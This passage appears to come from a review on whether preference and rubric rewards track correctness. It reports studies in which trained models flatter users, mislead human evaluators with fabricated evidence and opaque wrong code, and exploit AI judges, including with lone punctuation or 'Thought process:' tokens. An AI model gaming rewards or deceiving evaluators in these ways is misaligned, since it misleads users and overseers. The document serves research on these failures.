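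For a more direct test, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. They compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that agrees with the user convincingly. To produce the sycophantic replies, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. The preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. This is partly because the sycophantic replies were polished and the bare corrections offered little detail. The explained corrections were a fairer comparison. Claude 2's preference model usually scored them above the sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time, so it was little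 better than chance.

Five crowd-workers without internet access judged each pair of responses. They tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They made mistakes because they couldn't always tell whether a well-argued response was true. Flattery can't explain these mistakes, since the workers were not the users who held the misconception.

The same weakness shows up when the preference model selects answers. The researchers drew 4,096 replies per misconception from a model they had instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, an ideal evaluator that always preferred truthful replies would have selected a truthful one about three quarters of the time. Claude 2's preference model did so only about a quarter of the time. It did somewhat better when the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthful answers,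 so it could distinguish true from false better than its ordinary scores indicated.

A later paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), narrows the finding by examining three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preference data therefore encourages flattery only in some cases, depending on the subject, the user and how the data were collected. An evaluator can still do harm in training even if its mistakes are confined to a few kinds of prompt.

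### Length and formatting

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) had ten AI agents each turn the same base model into an assistant. Visitors to a conference and a website then asked questions and voted between two anonymous answers. In the 999 votes that picked a winner between answers of different lengths, the longer answer won 72% of the time. It won 57% of the time when the lengths were nearly equal, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Voters also favored answers with lists and bold text.

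Long answers may deserve to win, since many of the questions asked for analysis or explanation, where a fuller answer is often better. The votes don't record which answers were correct. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) paired correct and incorrect answers from the same model to the same question. A baseline that scored answers by length alone picked the correct one in 46% of all pairs and 31% of the programming pairs. The questions and models differ from those in the arena, so one can't combine the percentages, but on questions of this kind length is no sign of correctness.

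In the second stage of *RSI Arena*, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had come last, with a median answer of 61 tokens. Its successor's median answer was 508 tokens, and the rating rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 points below, even after adjustment for length and formatting. Across the ten assistants, changes in rating were not clearly related to changes in benchmark scores (the correlation was −0.19, but with ten models anything between −0.65 and 0.65 could be chance).

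Answer length only partly explained the ratings. One assistant gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before, and the top-rated one kept its place while its answers got shorter. In the first stage, Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between people's ratings and overall benchmark progress. However, ratings did not track scores in competition mathematics, and the assistant with the best score on one such test, AIME 2026, ranked eighth of ten in the votes. Votes can therefore be a good indicator of general ability but a poor one of a particular kind of correctness.

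### Approval without correctness

These studies mostly compare answers that already exist. Wen and colleagues instead tested what happens when a policy trains on human approval, using tasks with known answers. In the first task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, another model of the same size wrote programs. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

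The researchers trained the question-answering model with PPO against two reward models. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, and the other on people's judgments of arguments like those in the task. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they used a proxy. Their human evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests available. The correlation between this proxy and a human verdict was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two humans' verdicts (0.63). The correlation between actual correctness and a human verdict was only 0.49.

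Forty-five evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training and earned bonuses for correct judgments. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The correctness of the outputs barely changed in any of the three settings.

| Setting | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Evaluators' false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
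| Questions, reward from judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the second setting, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. In the programming results, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4. An extra approval lowers the error rate if the program is correct and raises it if the program is wrong, so practically the whole net increase in approval went to wrong programs. The true-positive rate must have stayed about the same while the false-positive rate rose by 18 points, so Youden's J fell by roughly 18 points.

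The evaluators put slightly more effort into programs from the trained model, spending longer on them and writing more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, and they often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the evaluator judged it correct, whereas the original model's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test the evaluator tried. On the reading task, the trained model's answers included more convincing fabricated evidence, such as statistics, and their arguments for wrong conclusions were more consistent.

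The researchers also trained models on actual correctness to check whether any reinforcement learning makes outputs more persuasive. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the fault lay mostly in the reward. It is less certain how far the result extends to larger models, since a stronger model might earn approval more easily by being right. The time limits also matter, although three minutes is more than many people spend on a vote.

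Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

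OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, relied on the users' approval, and later called that the wrong decision. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to too much weight on short-term feedback. Neither account gives numbers, and because OpenAI made several changes at once, nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. The episode does show that users in a trial can prefer a model that its makers withdraw within days.

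### How well reward models pick the right answer

Several benchmarks measure the first premise more directly by checking whether a reward model scores a correct answer above a wrong one. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues, uses questions on general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following whose answers a program can check. Four models answered each of their questions 32 times, so the wrong answers are mistakes that models make naturally. In 2024 the best reward model chose the correct answer in 69% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it did so in 59%.

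RM-Bench also tests the effect of style by giving the wrong answer the more elaborate style in its hard setting. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), it has 1,327 prompts: 757 on mathematics and code, 441 on safety, and 129 chat prompts whose wrong answers contain planted factual errors. RewardBench 2 requires models to pick the best of four responses, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that they score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. A high total score on RewardBench 2 is still limited evidence that a model can judge correctness. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) reports that only 658 of the 1,753 examples outside one specially scored category concern factual accuracy or mathematics. Most of the rest test whether a response stays relevant or refuses a harmful request.

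Reward models improved a lot in 2025. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million curated comparisons plus others whose labels the researchers had reversed. *Skill-RM* (2026) gives an AI judge rubrics, reference answers and tools to use, and scores nearly as high as the Skywork model.

| Evaluator | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
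| Guessing | 50 | 50 | about 25 |
| Best in Frick and colleagues, 2024 | 69 | – | – |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, July 2025 | 87.2 | 96.0 | 86.5 |
| *Skill-RM*, June 2026 | – | 91.5 | 85.0 |
| *Diffusion Reward Models*, September 2026 | 63.8 | 68.8 | 65.6 |

The Skywork model scores 93.5 on RM-Bench's hard setting, where an earlier model from the same developers scored 42.1, worse than guessing. Careful training can therefore remove much of the influence of style, at least for the kinds of style in the benchmark. On RewardBench 2, the newer model scores 87.9 for factuality and 83.1 for mathematics.

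These results support the weak form of the premise, that a good reward model trained on preferences picks correct answers much more often than wrong ones. But 87.2% accuracy is some way short of soundness, since it means choosing the wrong answer in about one pair in eight. The pairs also leave out the most dangerous cases, because Frick and colleagues discarded every question that a model always got wrong, where no evaluator could pick a correct answer, and most of those it got right less than 10% of the time. A policy will meet such questions in training, and a reward model will still favour one wrong answer over the others. The answers also come from 2024 models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, whose mistakes may be easier to spot than those of a current policy.

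Choosing the best of many answers is harder than choosing between two. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) used PPE's records for 14 evaluators, most of them older reward models, and had each pick one of 32 answers. It compared them with a rule that always picks the answer in the same position, such as the seventh, regardless of content. The position was the one that turned out best in hindsight, which gives the rule some advantage. Across the five subjects, the evaluators did worse than the rule in 30 of 70 cases.

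Benchmark scores don't reliably predict the results of training either. Frick and colleagues found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* reports a high correlation between its own scores and later performance. But *R-Align* (2026) trained policies using two AI judges that had similar scores on RewardBench 2 and two other tests. One policy's performance collapsed across general tasks, science, code and instruction-following while its reward kept rising.

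### What a human would believe

All of these tests rely on questions whose answers somebody knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, consider what human verdicts could teach a model about questions people can't check. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. To predict what the cameras will show, it has to keep track of what happens in the vault, including things the cameras miss. For example, a thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The owners therefore train another part of the system, the reporter, on cases where people can judge the answer, so that it can answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

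Two different reporters would do well in this training. One, the direct translator, answers according to what the AI knows about the vault. The other, the human simulator, answers with what a person looking at the screen would believe. If the training labels are all correct, both reporters fit them perfectly, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. If people mislabelled some cases, the simulator fits better because it reproduces their mistakes. The difference appears only when the thief's picture is in place, and then the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

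The same ambiguity applies to a reward model, which could learn to give the higher score to the correct answer or to the answer a rater would believe. These two rules agree wherever raters judge correctly, but only the second also fits the labels where raters are wrong.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that a trustworthy training method should work even in the worst case, where the simulator is the easier rule to learn. It doesn't predict that training will produce a simulator, and the evidence on which rule networks actually learn is mixed. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, fine-tuned large models on error-filled demonstrations from smaller ones. In all four of their settings, the large models outperformed the small ones, which a perfect imitator could not have done. But they also performed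 far worse than the same models fine-tuned on correct demonstrations, so they had learned many of the errors too. Wen and colleagues' programming results fit a simulator better, because the trained model's wrong programs passed unseen tests that human evaluators wrote later. Neither experiment covers the case that matters most to the argument, where nobody can check the answers, because researchers can't score those answers.

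### Better raters

Evaluators with more expertise, more time and better tools would surely bring preference somewhat closer to correctness. The right answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem that the users' votes had missed. Skywork's developers found that having people check the comparisons raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1. Adding twelve million unchecked comparisons brought no improvement.

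How far this goes is less clear. One of the reward models in the reading task was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit, and training a policy against it still raised the false-positive rate by 24 points. The people this policy misled did have a time limit, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers with no time limit would have caught the errors. In the programming task, evaluators could run the code, but this helped only when they thought of an input on which the program failed. Experts are also scarce. DeepSeek's mathematics run needed scores for more than nine million answers. Experts can label only a sample of that many, so a reward model has to extrapolate from their labels to the rest.

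AI critics could help the experts check more work in the same time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out errors in code for human reviewers. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. It invented some bugs too, but people working with it reported fewer imaginary bugs than it did alone and caught a similar number of real ones.

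This is good evidence that assistance finds errors that unaided raters miss, but weaker evidence about the errors that remain after a policy has trained against the assisted raters. OpenAI's critic learned largely from bugs that people had inserted deliberately, and methods that catch deliberate flaws can miss unintended ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. They found it hardly better than chance on misleading programs from their own model, although it was nearly perfect at recognising flawed code from a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage programs. A critic also adds little if it misses the same mistakes as the policy, and the rater may become more confident when it reports no errors.

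Preferences are sometimes the right target. If a reader likes one poem better than another, there is no further fact for the reward model to miss. But developers can seldom train on taste alone. Of the questions in *RSI Arena* that could be sorted by type, 7% were about writing, 13% about facts, 12% about mathematics and 8% about code. A vote on an explanation covers both its accuracy and its tone, and a reward model that returns a single number can let a friendlier tone offset a factual error. Even on matters of taste, what people prefer after one reply can differ from what they prefer after a month, as OpenAI acknowledged when it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

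### Correcting the training data instead

Ye and colleagues simulated training with unreliable human raters on school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. A small model stood in for the human. It wrote the demonstrations used to fine-tune a larger model, and a classifier built on the same small model then compared pairs of the larger model's answers. Several rounds of DPO on these comparisons improved the larger model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. When the researchers replaced the classifier with an oracle that checked answers against the truth, DPO worked, even for a model fine-tuned on the flawed demonstrations.

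They trace the failure to the KL penalty. When the penalty was weak, the policy learned to exploit the comparer's mistakes, but a strong penalty kept it too close to the starting model to unlearn the errors in the demonstrations.

Their remedy, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to revise the dataset. The fine-tuned model writes an alternative to each demonstration, the unreliable comparer chooses between the two, and the alternative replaces the demonstration if chosen. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the revised dataset and repeat the process. The method beat DPO in all the simulated settings, usually by a few percentage points, and also in a study where people wrote and compared answers under time pressure.

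Comparisons can improve the dataset even when the comparer makes mistakes. Suppose half the demonstrations are correct, 60% of the model's alternatives are correct, and mistakes are independent. Both versions are then correct 30% of the time, and exactly one is correct 50% of the time. A comparer that picks the correct one in 70% of those mixed cases produces a dataset that is 30% + 35% = 65% correct, better than either source. A comparer that guesses produces one that is 55% correct, which is worse than keeping all the model's own answers. However, the calculation depends on independence, and Ye and colleagues expect errors on complex tasks to be systematic. If the comparer prefers the same wrong answers that the model produces, refinement will replace correct demonstrations with them.

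## Written principles, rubrics and correctness

In constitutional AI, a language model guided by written principles does much of the human rater's job, so the first premise becomes that complying with those principles is evidence of correctness. Developers can ask an AI judge whether an answer complies with a principle, whether it meets a listed criterion, or whether it is true. The verdicts often differ, because an honest reply can be false and a reply can mention every item on a list while getting several of them wrong.

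Some principles explicitly mention correctness, but telling a judge to "choose the more accurate answer" doesn't give it any way to find out which answer that is. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give an example from a collection of answers in which people had marked the errors. A user asked how much it typically costs to add a storey to a home. The assistant looked up three passages and replied that they gave no basis for a figure, but one of them gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot, possibly rising to 400 or 500. When Kumar and colleagues showed an AI judge the answer alone, it found nothing wrong in any of three separate runs. When they added the passages, it flagged the answer and cited the range.

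This answer is wrong, but nothing in its wording shows that, and it would do well under most principles about honesty. It states a limit and contains no made-up figure, so a judge looking for the more honest or more careful reply has good reason to prefer it to one that confidently gives a price. It would also meet a criterion such as "does not guess when information is missing".

Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims labelled for whether a source supports them. The worst judge with the source easily beat the best one without it. Balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims, where guessing scores 0.5) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Youden's J rose from at most 0.17 to at least 0.55.

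Acting on an uninformed judge's complaints can also make answers worse. In one test, a model revised its answers to prompts that set formal constraints, such as a word limit, using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the task. The share of constraints it satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. The share rose to 87% when the researchers only told the model to revise, and to 90% when they gave it a perfect list of its mistakes. Feedback from a judge that saw the user's request without the constraints lowered the share nearly as much as feedback from the judge that saw nothing.

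### Tests of constitutional judges

Bai and colleagues tested their judge on 438 pairs of replies that Anthropic researchers had written or collected and then ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models already agreed with the researchers on well over 90% of the 221 older pairs, so the team wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle points of harmlessness, including cases where a harmless and helpful reply should rank above an evasive one. When the largest models reasoned step by step, they came close to the accuracy of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons.

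That was good evidence that a language model could stand in for raters on harmlessness, but much weaker evidence that it could judge facts, because the accuracy figure combines all three qualities and the harder pairs hardly test factual knowledge. The judge's probabilities were also reasonably well calibrated, meaning that when it gave a reply an 80% chance of being the better one, the researchers had ranked that reply higher about 80% of the time. This too is weak evidence about facts, because a judge can predict the researchers' preferences with well-calibrated probabilities and still be wrong about facts such as the population of Jakarta.

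Training for too long against these judgments produced replies that were too harsh or contained stock phrases. Most replies to provocative prompts included something like "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The reply to a question about whether white people are superior to other races correctly answered no, then assured the user of their worth. Such reassurance fits a principle that favours the kinder reply, but it doesn't help answer the question. Rewording the principles to discourage accusatory replies helped, as did using 16 principles instead of one, though the researchers judged this by reading samples.

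In 2022, Anthropic worked from a list of separate principles. Its current document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), is instead a long explanation of the values the company wants its model Claude to have and the reasons for them. According to *Claude's new constitution*, the January 2026 announcement, Anthropic uses the document at various stages of training. Claude also uses it to construct training data, including conversations, responses in line with the constitution's values, and rankings of possible responses, which can help train later versions.

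The announcement gives no figures on how often those rankings put the correct answer first. According to the announcement, the constitution sets high standards of honesty, which should discourage some errors, such as invented citations. But a statement is honest if it matches what the speaker believes, and that belief can be false. If a model learned a wrong date in training, stating that date is honest, and a judge that learned the same date will not flag the error.

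### Values, facts and pretraining

A model that trains on its own judgments receives no new information, so it is puzzling that it can improve at all. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) offers an explanation for the case of values. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which includes constitutional AI.) Under its latent value hypothesis, pretraining on the web gives a model a good deal of information about what people consider harmful, but the model doesn't fully use it when writing. A written principle makes the model use that information when choosing between two answers, and training on those choices then carries it over into the model's writing.

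Young makes this precise with a linear model. Let $h(x,y)$ be the network's internal representation of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, a long list of numbers. The true safety of the answer is assumed to be

$$S(x,y) = \langle h(x,y), v^* \rangle + \varepsilon$$

where $v^*$ is a direction in the space of representations, the angle brackets measure how far $h$ extends along it, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of safety that the representation doesn't capture. The untrained policy favours answers that extend along another direction, $w$. A judge with a principle favours those that extend along a third, $v_c$. Training on the judge's choices with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ moves the policy's direction from $w$ to $w + v_c/\beta$.

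In Young's two-dimensional example, the safety direction $v^*$ is (1, 0), the untrained policy's direction $w$ is (0.1, 0.995) and the principle's direction $v_c$ is (0.95, 0.31). The untrained policy has almost no preference for safe answers, because its component along $v^*$ is only 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, adding the principle's direction to the policy's gives (1.05, 1.305), and rescaling this to length one gives a component of 0.63 along $v^*$. A badly chosen principle with the direction (−0.8, 0.6) would instead bring that component to −0.40, so the policy would favour unsafe answers. Young warns that a well-meant principle about not being preachy might have a similar effect.

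There is also a ceiling. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between true safety and the part of it that the representation captures, and $\sigma_S$ the standard deviation of safety across answers. Even with the best possible principle, choosing between two answers falls short of a perfect choice by an average of

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

For $\rho = 0.8$ the shortfall is about 0.11 standard deviations. For $\rho = 0$ it is 0.56, the same as picking at random.

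Young reports no new experiments, but existing findings fit the hypothesis. Researchers found that a single direction controls refusals in 13 chat models and is already present before any safety training. Others found that results get worse when a smaller model supplies the judgments. But the linear assumption is strong, and it fails for qualities such as formality, where both too much and too little are bad.

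The hypothesis extends to some facts. A model may well have learned both a popular misconception and its correction but repeat the misconception because it is more common in ordinary text. A principle about accuracy could then bring out the correction, much as a principle about harm brings out a judgment about harm. This matches Young's view that the training draws out what the model already knew and teaches it no new facts.

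This helps little with most factual errors. Harmfulness is plausibly one quality, or a few, that recur across millions of prompts, so one direction can serve for all of them. Facts such as the boiling point of water in La Paz and the side effects of a drug share no such quality. At best, there might be a direction for what the model represents as true, and training along it would make the model's answers agree better with those representations, including the mistaken ones. If pretraining never covered a fact, $\rho$ is close to zero for that question and no wording of the principle will help. Young makes a similar point about values that were rare in the pretraining data or emerged after it, for which human feedback remains necessary.

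Another difference is that Young treats values as having no external ground truth, so the values in the pretraining data can serve as the target. For facts, what people have written on the web is only evidence of what is true.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can supply facts that a principle leaves out. One criterion in a medical rubric gives credit for stating that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. The judge needs no medical knowledge to apply this criterion because it only has to find the statement in the answer. Whoever wrote the rubric is responsible for the statement's accuracy.

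Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a model trains on rubric scores. For each criterion $k$ the judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Desirable properties have positive weights $w_k$ and undesirable ones have negative weights, and the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

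Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for stating a drug's starting dose, 3 for advising the patient to see a doctor, and −2 for any medically incorrect statement. An accurate answer that gives only the dose scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. An answer that gives the dose, recommends a doctor and adds a false claim about side effects scores (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8. The answer with the false claim scores higher even though the judge marked every criterion correctly.

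The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. They compared a weak training judge (GPT-4o-mini) with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). To check whether rising rewards were deserved, they had a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) mark the same answers against the same rubrics. They did not use the panel's verdicts in training.

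Their main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% medicine, 75.8% science | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
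| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 83% agreement describes the judge's marks on the untrained model's answers, whereas the exploitation rate describes the marks that the policy gained during training. By the end of training, the panel considered about two thirds of the marks gained in medicine undeserved. The high starting rates may partly reflect random errors, since a judge that wavers on a criterion will sometimes switch from no credit to credit without any change in the answer. Random errors are a less likely explanation for the later rise. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise in medicine, so a more capable policy did not avoid the problem.

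The weak judge was still useful for a while. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with it improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277. With the strong judge, the score rose to 0.316 and stayed there. The weak judge's own scores kept rising almost to the end of training, so they did not indicate when to stop.

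Mahmoud and colleagues found a better sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric into the prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to produce the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to cover what the rubric lists without being prompted. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. On the medical prompts, the untrained model scored about 0.75 with the rubric in the prompt and 0.25 without it, and training without the rubric in the prompt never raised the score above 0.38. Much of the content of a good answer was therefore in the rubric.

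### How rubric judges go wrong

The team sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three kinds. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a compound criterion, such as naming a drug but not its required dose, although the grading instructions explicitly prohibited this. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer hadn't stated, usually because the context made it plausible. In the remaining 29%, it matched too loosely, accepting a related concept or mere relevance to the topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that they come more from the task of matching text to criteria than from the weakness of one model.

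These results use the panel as the reference, but the panel also consists of AI judges. Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against medical and scientific experts using macro-F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong training judge about 80, and the weak one about 75. The strong judge was therefore about as close to the experts on ordinary answers as the panel members were, so some of the credits counted as exploitation may have been deserved. Requiring all three panel members to reject a credit makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out, since they may share mistakes. The contrast between the weak and strong judges is more reliable than any single percentage.

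### Errors that no criterion mentions

Even if a judge applied every criterion perfectly, training can produce answers that do better under the rubric but worse when judged without it. In the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from before and after training. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. The panel models also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

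| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On this scale, a 5 for factual correctness means one or two minor errors, and a 3 means three or four incorrect claims. The same three models thus reversed their preference depending on which question they were asked. Judging well whether an answer met the criteria was not the same as judging whether it was correct.

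A likely cause is what the rubrics reward. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, those that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that required the judge to check whether the answer's claims were true carried only 3.6%. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer should include, but it is practically impossible for them to list all the ways it could be false or misleading. The trained policy's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones.

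The share of false claims hardly changed as rubric scores rose. The policy seems to have become less correct per answer without becoming much less correct per claim. The drop per answer still matters if an answer counts as correct only when every claim in it is true. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 10 claims is entirely true 60% of the time, and one with 30 claims 21% of the time.

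These results are correlational, and each configuration had a single training run. The judges without rubrics may also have rated the trained answers lower mainly for their length, since conciseness fell the most and the judges' instructions warned against padding. No physicians compared the two sets of answers. A stronger training judge roughly halved the fall in overall quality in medicine and reduced it from 1.65 to 0.31 points in science, so better judging also reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

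### Answers with a known key

JudgeBench tests AI judges more directly, using pairs of answers to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one answer is objectively right and the other is wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Rubric Armor* to test rubrics that a language model had written from the question alone. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, marked both answers against the rubric, and ties counted as half right.

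| JudgeBench subject | Rubric written in one step | Rubric after attack and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Reasoning | 53.7% | 67.1% |
| Mathematics | 70.6% | 83.3% |
| Coding | 69.2% | 72.6% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the one-step rubrics were almost useless for reasoning problems. To separate a right answer from a wrong one, a rubric must include the solution or something close to it, and here the model writing the rubric had to work that out for itself. A stronger model would no doubt score higher, so these figures aren't an upper limit on what AI judges can do in late 2026. Accuracy on such pairs also doesn't show how a judge behaves with text that isn't an attempt at an answer.

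Judges can fail badly on such text. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined judges that are given the correct reference answer and have to decide whether a model's answer matches it, which should be about the easiest task for an AI judge. Some accepted responses consisting only of a punctuation mark or an opening such as "Thought process:". *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports false-positive rates as high as 80 to 90% for these responses, across models including GPT-4o and Claude 4.

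These judges had the fact they needed, so they failed for a different reason than the judge without the passages on building costs. Larger judges were not reliably safer than mid-sized ones, and having them reason step by step did not reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's prompt reduced false positives considerably, as did extra training on examples of the problem. But any policy can output a colon, and a judge that accepts one is unsound in the strict sense, whatever its average accuracy. Once a policy finds the trick, training gives it no further incentive to solve problems.

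Other triggers are less absurd and so harder to notice. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a rubric judge to test whether a policy would learn to exploit them. They added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer contained certain words, a blessing, praise of itself or a particular format. In six of eight combinations of bias and dataset, the policy learned to earn the bonus, and its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. After training with the bonus for self-praise, a model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without any bonus and 42.8 before training. Policies learned to exploit a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. This is discouraging for rubrics, because features such as clear headings and a confident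 tone often do appear in good answers.

### Repairing rubrics

One easy fix is to make the reward less predictable. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random 30 to 50% of the criteria from each rubric at every training step. They scored all the answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so the scores stayed comparable. The intuition is that a trick that satisfies one criterion now earns reward only some of the time. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. With half the criteria removed, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3, which gives training a steadier signal.

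The researchers trained models with up to 8 billion parameters using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade them on other benchmarks. Without dropout, the largest model's score on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Dropping half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores hardly changed, but the decline afterwards shrank, in science from 21.5 points to 16.4.

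Rubric dropout therefore slows exploitation of a rubric's existing criteria but can't add missing ones. The stronger judge also applied rubrics, so the gains don't show that the answers contained fewer false statements.

Adversarial revision does add criteria. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe an answer that says Paris is the capital of France and lies in Asia. It gets full marks under a rubric that covers only the capital. In their method, one model looks for answers that satisfy the rubric but contain a serious defect, and another revises the rubric to catch them, for up to seven rounds. This produced the improvements on JudgeBench in the table above. Policies trained with the revised rubrics also did better than those trained with rival rubrics in 13 of 15 comparisons.

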